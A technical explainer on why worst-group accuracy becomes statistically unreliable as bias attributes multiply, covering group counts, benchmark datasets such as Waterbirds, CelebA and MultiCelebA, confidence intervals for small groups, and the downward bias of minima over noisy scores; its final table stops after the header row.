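# Why worst-group accuracy becomes unreliable as the number of bias attributes grows

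## What does worst-group accuracy measure, and what is a group when there are several biases?

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the part of the data where it does worst. Researchers use it when they suspect that a model gets most of its answers right by relying on a pattern that fails on a small, identifiable set of examples. These failures barely lower average accuracy because the examples are so few.

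A standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, in which a model classifies pictures of birds as "waterbird" or "landbird". *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the dataset's makers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. About 95% of the training pictures pair the bird with the expected background, so a model can get about 95% of them right by using only the background. A rule like this, learned from something other than the features that define the class, is called a shortcut. This one fails when the bird and background don't match, as with a duck in a bamboo forest.

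Ordinary training does little to discourage shortcuts. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average loss over the training set, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers and every example has equal weight. The background rule gets only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images wrong, so these errors add little to the average loss.

### From the average to the worst group

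A bias attribute is a property of the input, such as the background, that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it (much of the literature calls this a "spurious attribute"). A group g = (y, b₁, …, b_k) contains all the examples with class y and values b₁, …, b_k for the k bias attributes considered. Waterbirds has two classes and one bias attribute with two values, so it has four groups.

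Let Acc(g) be the share of examples in group g that the model classifies correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}(g), \qquad \mathrm{Unbiased} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} \mathrm{Acc}(g),$$

where |G| is the number of groups. WGA is worst-group accuracy. Unbiased accuracy is the plain average of the group accuracies, each group counting equally however many examples it has. Terms vary: Sagawa and colleagues work with the mirror image of WGA, the highest error rate of any group, while Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, who still use WGA as their main yardstick, call the unbiased figure "equal-group accuracy".

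CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, shows most clearly how much these numbers can differ. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the bias attribute, since few of the blond people in the training set are men. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, trained a standard image network on it with ERM. The network correctly classified 95.4% of non-blond women, 99.5% of non-blond men, 82.8% of blond women and 41.8% of blond men. Overall accuracy was 94.8%, unbiased accuracy 79.9% and WGA 41.8%. Blond men make up under 1% of the test set, so classifying all of them correctly would raise overall accuracy by only about half a point. A classifier that labels everyone "not blond" would score 87% overall, 50% unbiased and a WGA of zero.

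### The two standard datasets, counted

You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, give the number of images in every group of both datasets:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
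| | *Total* | *4,795* | *5,794* |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |
| | *Total* | *162,770* | *19,962* |

Other papers give different figures, some of them mistaken. Yi and colleagues report 2,880 blond women in the CelebA test set. The correct number is 2,480, which makes the groups add up to the 19,962 images in the official test split. They also swap the training counts of the two waterbird groups and list 6,993 Waterbirds test images, although their own group counts add up to 5,794. The difference of 1,199 is the size of the validation set, so the larger figure probably includes both sets. Holstege and colleagues list 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water, each of which differs by 12 from the figure above, but their counts of 56 waterbirds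 on land and 1,387 blond men match.

### What counts as a group when there are several attributes

With k attributes, the definition above gives one group for every combination of class and attribute values. The number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each attribute, which comes to 2^(k+1) when the class and all the attributes are binary. Attributes with more values make the number grow faster. You et al. also test on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with a binary label, and take race (three values) and gender (two values) as its attributes, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 groups.

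Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) divide the data more coarsely in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*. For each attribute, an example is bias-guiding (G) if it has the value most common in its class, and bias-conflicting (C) otherwise. An example's string of Gs and Cs is its pattern. With k attributes there are 2^k patterns, regardless of the number of classes or the number of values each attribute takes.

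Their benchmark MultiCelebA makes a convenient worked case. The class is whether a face has high cheekbones, and the two bias attributes are gender and age. Suppose that in training most high-cheekboned faces are female and most are young, and that most of the other faces are male and most are older. The eight groups then fall into four patterns, with gender as the first letter and age as the second:

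| Pattern | Group with high cheekbones | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| GG | Young women | Older men |
| GC | Older women | Young men |
| CG | Young men | Older women |
| CC | Older men | Young women |

Kim and colleagues chose this division because each pattern contains one group from each class, so the classification task still makes sense within every pattern. A model that relies on a shortcut will do well on the patterns where the shortcut agrees with the class and badly on the rest. Their ERM model scored 98.2% on GG, 89.2% on GC, 58.2% on CG and 19.0% on CC. A misleading age cue lowered accuracy by 9 points, a misleading gender cue by 40, and both together by 79, which is more than their sum. With two classes, 19% is far below chance, as one would expect of a model that relies mostly on gender and age. The same model was 97.0% accurate on test data with the same mix of groups as the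 training data.

The two divisions can give different scores for the same model. The accuracy on a pattern is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups, so the lowest group accuracy can never be higher than the lowest pattern accuracy and may be much lower. If the CC pattern held equal numbers from both classes, its 19% could be 19% on each group, or 38% on one and 0% on the other. When the classes are equally common in each pattern, the gap is largest for a model that always gives the same answer, which scores 50% on all four patterns but has a WGA of zero over the eight groups.

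Patterns also depend on which attribute value is most common in each class. In the hair-colour version of CelebA, women outnumber men among non-blond portraits (71,629 to 66,874) as well as blond ones. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes "woman" the guiding value in both classes and puts the test set's 7,535 non-blond men in the same conflicting pattern as its 180 blond men. Using the accuracies from Yi and colleagues, this combined pattern scores about 98%, which hides the failure on blond men. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem. They subsampled MultiCelebA so that 95.3% of the training images are guiding for gender and 95.3% are guiding for age, and on the hair-colour task they report the minimum over the usual four groups.

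A dataset's users can also merge attributes before forming groups. CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, is annotated for mentions of eight kinds of demographic identity. Yi and colleagues merge these into a single yes-or-no attribute, "mentions any of them", which gives four groups. Keeping all eight separate would give 2 × 2⁸ = 512 groups. A WGA therefore means little unless the reader knows which groups the minimum covers. The word "group" is best kept for the full combination of class and attribute values, and "pattern" for the strings of Gs and Cs.

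### Few images to learn from, few images to measure with

Small groups cause trouble in two places, and it is easy to run the two together.

One problem arises in training. A model that sees few examples of a group tends to do worse on that group, and more careful measurement will not change this. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on the CelebA hair-colour task, with extra weight on the rare groups. The narrowest network made mistakes on the training images but still got 74.4% of its worst group right in testing. The wide networks fitted every training image but got less than 40% right on their worst group, blond men. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that the large model fits the rare examples using details that do not carry over to new images. Their explanation is that training favours solutions with less to memorise. On Waterbirds, a model that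 uses the background has to memorise only the 240 training images whose background does not match the bird, whereas a model that uses the bird itself, which is harder to recognise, may have to memorise more.

They then checked this on synthetic data, where they could set the imbalance themselves. With the training set fixed at 3,000 points, a larger majority share made worst-group error higher for small and large models alike. With equal groups, the large models did better on the worst group than all of the small ones. (Since the total never changed, a larger majority always meant fewer minority examples, so the simulation cannot say whether the small share or the small number does the damage.)

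Factors other than rarity can also make a group hard, so the smallest group is not always the one with the lowest accuracy. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the bias attribute is the presence of a negation word. The smallest of the six training groups has 1,521 examples, and the ERM model of Yi and colleagues scored 81.4% on it. The model's lowest score, 66.6%, was on a group with 1,992 examples.

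Group size also matters in the test set. Acc(g) is meant to be the model's accuracy on all images of that kind, but we can only compute the share it gets right among the test images. One image changes the accuracy by 0.56 percentage points in a group of 180 blond men, and by 0.16 points in a group of 642 waterbirds on land. Holstege and colleagues use a Waterbirds validation set (the held-out images used to tune a model before the final test) with only 13 waterbirds on land, so one bird changes that group's accuracy by 7.7 points. A smaller group makes the measured accuracy less certain, even though the model is the same. A different 180 blond men would have given a somewhat different accuracy.

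Of the two standard datasets, CelebA has about 25 times as many training images of its smallest group as Waterbirds does, but fewer than a third as many test images. In the original Waterbirds validation and test sets, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds so that, as Sagawa and colleagues put it, accuracy on the rare groups "can be more accurately estimated". A plain average over this test set therefore doesn't reflect the mix of images in training, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by the training proportions to get an average that does.

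It is easy to make more images of a rare combination by pasting more ducks into forests. In photographs of real people, however, a combination that is rare in the training set is usually rare in the test set too, because both sets come from the same pool. Each added attribute leaves fewer examples of each combination in both sets.

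## How fast does the smallest group shrink as bias attributes are added?

It depends mainly on how rarely each attribute conflicts with the class. Take the examples of one class, and suppose that a share q of them conflict with the first bias attribute. Now add a second attribute that also conflicts in a share q of the examples, whatever the value of the first. A share q × q of the class then conflicts with both. After k such attributes the share that conflicts with all of them is q^k, and if the class y makes up a share π_y of the dataset, the all-conflicting examples of that class make up

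$$\pi_y \, q^k$$

of the whole. With binary attributes these examples form a single group, and as long as q is below one half it is the smallest group in its class. At q = 5% every added attribute makes it 20 times smaller. Even with no bias at all (q = 50%) every added attribute halves it.

Real attributes are seldom independent, so the general form is a product of conditional probabilities. Writing C_j for "conflicts with attribute j",

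$$P(C_1,\dots,C_k \mid y) = P(C_1\mid y)\;P(C_2\mid y, C_1)\cdots P(C_k\mid y, C_1,\dots,C_{k-1}).$$

Each factor is the share of the remaining examples that also conflict with the next attribute. If conflicts tend to occur together, the later factors are larger than q and the group shrinks more slowly. If they tend to exclude each other, it shrinks faster.

### MultiCelebA, image by image

MultiCelebA follows the simple product almost exactly. In the version with two bias attributes, 95.3% of the training images are guiding for each, so q is 4.7% for both. The appendix by Kim and colleagues lists the number of images in each group, which allows a check:

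| Pattern (gender, age) | Product rule | High cheekbones | Without | Both classes | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 0.953 × 0.953 = 90.82% | 44,582 | 16,220 | 60,802 | 90.81% |
| GC | 0.953 × 0.047 = 4.48% | 2,200 | 800 | 3,000 | 4.48% |
| CG | 0.047 × 0.953 = 4.48% | 2,200 | 800 | 3,000 | 4.48% |
| CC | 0.047 × 0.047 = 0.22% | 110 | 40 | 150 | 0.22% |
| *Total* | | *49,092* | *17,860* | *66,952* | |

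We can infer little about faces in general from the fit, because Kim and colleagues set these proportions, but it does show how two strong biases affect a large dataset. The 0.22% usually quoted for MultiCelebA covers both classes, but the smallest single group, young women without high cheekbones, makes up only 0.06% of the training set. MultiCelebA has 14 times as many training images as Waterbirds, yet its smallest group has 40 images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds.

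The product rule requires the attributes to be independent within each class. Over the whole training set, gender and age are strongly correlated (94% of the women are young, against 16% of the men), but only because both are correlated with high cheekbones. Multiplying the overall shares (27% without high cheekbones, 71% women, 71% young) instead of using the shares of women and young people within the class would put the smallest group at 13.5% of the data, over 200 times its real share.

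Kim and colleagues also use a version with a third attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, and report that 0.07% of the training images, or about 47 of 66,952, conflict with all three. If the third attribute were as skewed as the other two and independent of them, the share would be 0.047³, or about 0.01%, which is about 7 images. Dividing 0.07% by 0.22% suggests that about 32% of the images that conflict on gender and age also conflict on the mouth. Both percentages are rounded, so the true share could be a few percentage points higher or lower. We also can't tell from this share whether the mouth attribute is weakly skewed in general or whether its conflicts cluster among these particular faces. Kim and colleagues trained only on the two-attribute version and added the third attribute for evaluation, which suggests that they did not adjust its natural frequency.

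Splitting by class divides the 47 images into two smaller groups. If the split has the same proportions as it did for the 150, about 34 images have high cheekbones and 13 do not. In any split, the smaller group has at most 23 images.

### Correlated attributes help less than they seem to

A conditional share of 0.32 instead of 0.047 makes the all-conflicting group larger, but it shrinks the groups that conflict on only one attribute. Suppose two binary attributes each conflict in a share q of a class, and let s be the share that conflicts on both. The two groups that conflict on only one attribute then each have a share of q − s, which falls as s rises. If every face that conflicts on gender also conflicts on age, s equals q and both of these groups are empty. The smallest group is largest when s = q/2, which at q = 4.7% gives each of the three rarer groups 2.35% of the class.

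The same argument gives a ceiling for any number of binary attributes. Within a class, the examples that conflict with the first attribute make up a share q, and the other k − 1 attributes divide them into 2^(k−1) groups. The smallest of these groups can't exceed the average, so

$$\text{smallest share} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_y\, q}{2^{\,k-1}}$$

whatever the correlations. With five attributes, q = 5% and two equally common classes, the ceiling is 0.16% of the dataset, while independent attributes would give 0.000016%. Correlation can therefore make an enormous difference to the smallest group, but every further attribute still halves the most that it could contain.

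Kim and colleagues faced this trade-off when they looked for more bias attributes. They required each new attribute to correlate with the class and rejected any that duplicated one already chosen. They built a four-attribute version, with smiling as the fourth, but found it difficult to go beyond five attributes in existing collections of natural images, even in CelebA, which has 40 annotated attributes. They also warn that adding attributes often leaves some groups empty, and that a group with no test examples is left out of the evaluation.

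### When the expected count falls below one

A group that exists in the population can still be absent from a dataset. If the group's share of the population is s, a random sample of n examples misses it with probability (1 − s)^n, which is close to e^(−ns) when s is small. A group with an expected count, ns, of 3 is therefore missing from about 5% of samples. With an expected count of 1 it is missing from about 37%, and with 0.1, from about 90%.

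Benchmarks with strong biases reach this point at about four attributes. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 4,000 images per class, after adding four artificial shortcuts to the pictures: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agrees with the class 95% of the time, independently of the others. Alavi takes the minimum over the 2⁴ = 16 patterns of agreement and disagreement, without splitting them by class. The product rule gives the expected number of training images in each:

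| Shortcuts that conflict | Number of patterns | Expected images in each, out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,516 |
| 1 | 4 | 343 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 |

A training set sampled this way has a 95% chance of containing no image that conflicts with all four shortcuts. According to Alavi, methods that rely on group labels do poorly because the worst groups are "nearly empty in training". The test set avoids this problem because the shortcuts are drawn onto the pictures, so Alavi can put any combination of them on every test image and score every pattern on the full test set.

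The other solution is to weaken the biases. In *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) built Multi-Bias MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which seven other features of the image (the digit's colour, a letter, an item of clothing and so on) are each correlated with the digit. In their dataset with colour as the only bias, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the images conflicted with it. If a fraction q of images conflicts with each of seven independent biases, the fraction that conflicts with all seven is q⁷. At q = 5%, that is about one image in 23,000 training sets of 55,000 images each. To keep the dataset trainable, they raised q to 10%, 20% and 30%. The expected number of training images that conflict with all seven biases is still only 0.006 at 10%, 0.7 at 20% and 12 at 30%, and those 12 are spread over ten digits.

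A dataset with seven biases usually has weaker biases than a dataset with one, because otherwise its rare groups would have no examples. This makes it hard to compare benchmarks by their number of bias attributes.

### More groups than images

Attributes with many values can produce more groups than there are images. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST, another digit-reading task, which has seven bias attributes, including background colour, texture and the position of the digit. In training, each attribute has ten possible values and takes the one that goes with the digit 70% of the time, and otherwise one of the other nine at random.

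By the definition of a group used here, ten digits and seven ten-valued attributes give 10 × 10⁷ = 10⁸ groups. Shrestha and colleagues give the number of groups as 10 raised to the number of labelled attributes, or 10⁷. That formula leaves out the class y, although their own definition of a group, g = (y, b₁, …, b_E), includes it.

The training images are spread very unevenly over these groups. For each digit, the group in which all seven attributes guide makes up 0.7⁷, or 8.2%, of the images. An image has a probability of 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%, of conflicting on all seven attributes. Each attribute has nine conflicting values, so this probability is split among 9⁷ (almost 4.8 million) groups, and each group's expected share is about 5 in 100 billion of the digit's images.

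Balancing the test set does not fill the groups either. In the Biased MNIST test set, every attribute value is equally likely for every digit, so all 10⁸ groups have the same share, and an average of one image per group would take 100 million images. A later version of the dataset with six bias attributes, described in *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022), has 10,000 test images. That many images can cover at most one in 10,000 of the original version's groups. If they fall into those groups at random, the expected number of pairs sharing a group is about 0.5, so nearly every group with any images has exactly one.

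What does WGA mean then? For an empty group, Acc(g) is zero divided by zero. Someone has to decide what to do with it, and there are two obvious choices:

- Count it as zero. WGA is then zero for every model, including a perfect one.
- Leave it out. The minimum then runs over whichever groups happen to be in the test set.

Kim and colleagues warn about the natural choice, which is to leave a group with no test examples out of the WGA. One problem is that this can hide a failure. Suppose a model gets every example wrong in a group that makes up 0.01% of the population. A random test set of 10,000 examples misses this group 37% of the time, and the reported WGA is then the accuracy on some other group. The other 63% of the time, the same model gets a WGA of zero.

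The second problem appears when each remaining group has only one image. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum et al., 2024) points out that a model's accuracy on a group of one can only be 0 or 1. The minimum over thousands of such groups is 0 unless the model makes no mistakes on any of them, so a model with 99.9% accuracy and a model that guesses would both get a WGA of 0. Unbiased accuracy is the average over groups, so with one image per group it equals ordinary accuracy and also gives no information about groups.

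### The same problem in natural data

Biased MNIST is artificial, and one could object that nobody would cross seven ten-valued attributes in practice. Visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, produces similar numbers without anyone designing them. The GQA dataset sorts its questions into "local groups", each defined by a type of question and the main thing it asks about, such as the colours of bags. Shrestha and colleagues count 133,328 local groups in their 2021 study and treat each one as a value of a bias attribute. (These groups leave out the answer. Crossing them with the dataset's 1,833 answer classes would give about 244 million, though most of the combinations make no sense.)

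Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, give the sizes of the evaluation sets, both for GQA and for GQA-OOD, the benchmark they derived from it to test models on unusual answers:

| Evaluation set | Questions | Local groups present | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA validation | 132,062 | 36,832 | 3.6 |
| GQA test | 12,578 | 7,803 | 1.6 |
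| GQA-OOD validation | 51,045 | 3,849 | 13.3 |
| GQA-OOD test | 2,796 | 471 | 5.9 |

The count of 133,328 groups is far above the 36,832 in the GQA validation set, so it presumably comes from the training questions. At most 471 of the 133,328 groups, or 0.35%, appear in the GQA-OOD test set. These groups are larger than those in GQA because Kervadec and colleagues kept only groups where some answers are much more common than others. Even so, the test set has only 1,063 questions with a rare answer, about two per group. Kervadec and colleagues pool these questions into a single "tail" accuracy instead of scoring each group.

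The number of groups also affects training. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the methods Shrestha and colleagues tested, normally draws examples from every group at each training step. This is easy on CelebA, which has four groups, but Biased MNIST and GQA had more groups than a training step has examples, so the researchers drew from 16 randomly chosen groups at each step.

Audits of how fairly a model treats different people meet the same arithmetic. Himmelreich and colleagues count the subgroups that a European audit might have to cover. They assume three yes-or-no attributes, a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities:

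$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592.$$

Six attributes already produce 2,592 subgroups, and they do not include age, which the law also protects. An audit of 10,000 people would have fewer than four per subgroup on average, and far fewer in the rare ones. Audit data also tend to be scarce, since someone has to establish the right answer for each person before checking the model's. The count overstates how many subgroups have people in them, because some attributes overlap and leave some combinations nearly empty even in the population. For example, a person's ethnic background largely determines the yes-or-no attribute of being non-white.

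Fairness researchers usually define a subgroup by the attributes alone, as Himmelreich and colleagues do here. This report also defines groups by class, so a binary class would split each subgroup into two groups and double the count to 5,184. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) notes that with many subgroups, some may lack one class altogether. An attribute-only count does not show these empty groups, because the subgroup still has people in it.

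The table below applies the product rule to the simplest case, with independent binary attributes and two equally common classes, so the smallest share is q^k/2. It also gives the dataset size at which the smallest group would have 100 examples on average.

| Bias attributes (k) | Groups | Smallest share, q = 5% | Examples needed | Smallest share, q = 30% | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
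| 1 | 4 | 2.5% | 4,000 | 15% | 670 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.125% | 80,000 | 4.5% | 2,200 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.006% | 1.6 million | 1.35% | 7,400 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.0003% | 32 million | 0.41% | 25,000 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.000016% | 640 million | 0.12% | 82,000 |
| 6 | 128 | 0.0000008% | 12.8 billion | 0.036% | 270,000 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.00000004% | 256 billion | 0.011% | 910,000 |

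## How far can chance move a worst-group score?

By about five points either way for the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, and by twenty or more for the groups that are left after three or four attributes. The arithmetic begins with a single group. Suppose that a model would classify a share p of all images of some kind correctly, and that the test set holds a random sample of n of them. Give each image a 1 if the model gets it right and a 0 if it doesn't. This score has mean p. With probability p it lies 1 − p above the mean, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

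$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent scores add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points for a group of 180 images and 8.4 points for a group of 18. In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which is 5.2 points for the larger group and 16.5 for the smaller.

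The standard error is largest when p is 50%, so a badly served group usually has a noisier score than a well served group of the same size. The 41.8% that Yi and colleagues measured on blond men has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 49%. (This is the uncertainty for one trained model. Retraining it with other seeds adds variation of its own, which a later section covers.)

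The formula doesn't include the size of the whole test set, so CelebA's other 19,782 test images don't make the estimate for its blond men more precise. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Its evaluation set has 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women and 620 are women over 80, but only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error for those six is 14.6 points. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity in the data, 8 have fewer than ten patients.

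The formula also assumes that the images are independent, so it understates how far chance can move a score on a dataset like CelebA, where many portraits show the same person. If a model tends to get all of a person's portraits right or all of them wrong, ten portraits of one man provide less information about its accuracy than one portrait each of ten men.

### Intervals for very small groups

The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, puts the measured accuracy p̂ into the formula in place of the unknown p and then takes p̂ ± 1.96 SE. It works well for hundreds of images and badly for a handful. If a model gets 18 out of 18 right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true accuracy is known exactly. If the model gets 15, 16 or 17 right, the upper end lies above 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 85% gets at least 15 of 18 right, and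 so produces one of these faulty intervals, about 72% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems with a small change. It asks which values of p are compatible with the data, and it computes the standard error from each candidate p instead of from p̂. The interval consists of every p for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

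$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, skips the normal approximation. It keeps every p that a two-sided test based on the binomial distribution would not reject. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but it usually makes them wider than they need to be. The three methods compare as follows:

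| Correct answers | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 of 180 | 79.8% to 90.2% | 79.1% to 89.5% | 78.9% to 89.9% |
| 17 of 18 | 83.9% to 105.0% | 74.2% to 99.0% | 72.7% to 99.9% |
| 18 of 18 | 100% to 100% | 82.4% to 100% | 81.5% to 100% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61.0% to 100% | 54.1% to 100% |

The choice between the Wald and Wilson intervals hardly matters with 180 images, but it can matter a great deal with 18. If the true accuracy is 95%, the model makes no mistakes in 40% of samples of 18 images. In each of those samples, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true accuracy. Its coverage is about 60%, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval.

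Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on the smaller sets. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already given much the same advice for small samples, and had found that the textbook rules about when the Wald interval is safe are untrustworthy. Tests for differences between groups have the same weakness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that when a small subgroup has a rate near 0 or 1, the estimated variance is artificially small, so a Wald test can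 show a difference that isn't there.

Bowyer and colleagues warn that when a large benchmark consists of distinct sub-tasks, its total size doesn't justify using large-sample formulas on each sub-task. They were writing about language-model benchmarks, but the warning applies directly to WGA.

### How many test images a group needs

Turning the formula around gives the number of images for a chosen margin of error e:

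$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

A margin of ±5 points at 80% accuracy requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 images. Halving the margin takes four times as many, 984. These counts are for the group alone. For a test set with the natural mix, the total is that number divided by the group's share. The table below uses MultiCelebA's training proportions, and its last two columns assume a test set as large as CelebA's, with 19,962 images.

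| Images that conflict on | Share | Test set needed for ±5 points | Images out of 19,962 | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given attribute | 4.7% | 5,200 | 938 | ±2.6 points |
| Gender and age | 0.22% | 112,000 | 44 | ±12 points |
| Gender, age and mouth | 0.07% | 351,000 | 14 | ±21 points |

CelebA has 202,599 images, including the training set. Testing with two attributes would take more than half of them, and testing with three would need more images than CelebA contains. The shares in the table also combine both classes, so individual groups are smaller. The smallest group under two attributes, young women without high cheekbones, has a share of 0.06% and would need a test set of about 412,000 images.

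### The lowest of several noisy scores

So far the errors have been symmetric: a group's measured accuracy is as likely to be too high as too low, more or less, and it is right on average. Taking the minimum changes this. Write Â(g) for the measured accuracy of group g, and g* for the group that the model truly serves worst. The lowest measured score can't be higher than the measured score of g*, whatever the sample. Averaging over all possible test sets gives

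$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat A(g)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(g^*)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{Acc}(g^*) \;=\; \min_g \mathrm{Acc}(g).$$

The measured WGA is therefore too low on average, unless g* comes out lowest in every sample. For example, suppose two groups both have a true accuracy of 85%, and each measurement independently comes out at 80% or 90% with equal probability. The minimum is 90% only if both measurements are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 80%, so the measured WGA averages 82.5% instead of 85%.

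For m equally accurate groups of the same size, and roughly normal errors, the expected minimum is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WGA}] \approx p - c_m\,\mathrm{SE}, \qquad c_m = m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{m-1}\,dz,$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and c_m is how far the lowest of m such variables falls below zero on average. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, give this integral and its value of 1.029 for four groups. For eight it is 1.42.

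A binary class and two binary attributes produce eight groups. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on every one. With 25 test images per group, the standard error is 7.1 points and the expected WGA is about 75%. With 250 per group, the expected WGA is about 82%. These expected values use a normal approximation, which is slightly too high for 25 images, where the exact binomial distribution gives 74.3%. With 25 images per group, at least one group scores 80% or lower 95% of the time, and the WGA reaches the true 85% in only about one in 400 test sets. A reader who saw "85% average, 75% worst group" would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model is less accurate on some group.

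Octadion and colleagues saw this effect in their study of prediction sets, where a classifier returns a set of labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of images for which it does. They set a separate threshold for each of the four groups in Waterbirds and in CelebA, which should have given every group 90% coverage on average. Mean coverage over groups was 90.2%, but the worst group averaged only 87.3%. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they simulated a procedure that was exactly valid for every group, with the same group sizes. Its worst-group coverage was 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, compared with the observed 86.6% and 88.0%, so chance explained most of the shortfall.

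Their further simulations show how the expected minimum coverage depends on the size of the smallest groups. It was 84.2% when each of the two rare groups had 13 images for setting the thresholds, and 88.0% when each had 250. These figures measure coverage rather than accuracy, and part of the noise comes from estimating the thresholds, but taking the minimum affects coverage and accuracy in the same way.

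### How the shortfall grows with the number of groups

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, offer a formula for this in an appendix. Their datasets cross K classes with K visual styles, such as a bird photograph redrawn in the manner of a Fauvist painting, which gives m = K² groups and as many as 400. To explain why WGA tends to fall as K grows, they treat the group accuracies as independent variables with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, and print

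$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WGA}] = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}.$$

The formula gives the right direction, but the equality doesn't hold in general because the mean and standard deviation alone don't determine the expected minimum. In the two-valued example above, σ is 5 points and no score can be more than 5 points below the mean, yet the formula puts the expected minimum of 64 such scores 14 points below the mean. When the distribution has a long lower tail, the expected minimum can be lower than the formula predicts.

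For normal variables the expression is a bound. Let M be the largest of m standard normal variables Z₁, …, Z_m (by symmetry, the lowest lies equally far below zero). For any t > 0,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_i}\big] \;=\; m\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second holds because the largest of m positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (log m)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log m), where it also equals √(2 log m). The ratio of this bound to the true value approaches 1 very slowly as m grows. The bound overstates the shortfall by 62% at m = 4, 33% at 16, 23% at 64, and about 17% at 400, the largest number that Mussard and colleagues can build.

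If the test set stays the same size, σ also grows with m, because each group has fewer images. The table below assumes 2,000 test images split equally among the groups and a model that is 85% accurate on every group.

| Binary attributes | Groups (m) | Images per group | SE, points | c_m | √(2 log m) | Expected WGA using c_m | Using √(2 log m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
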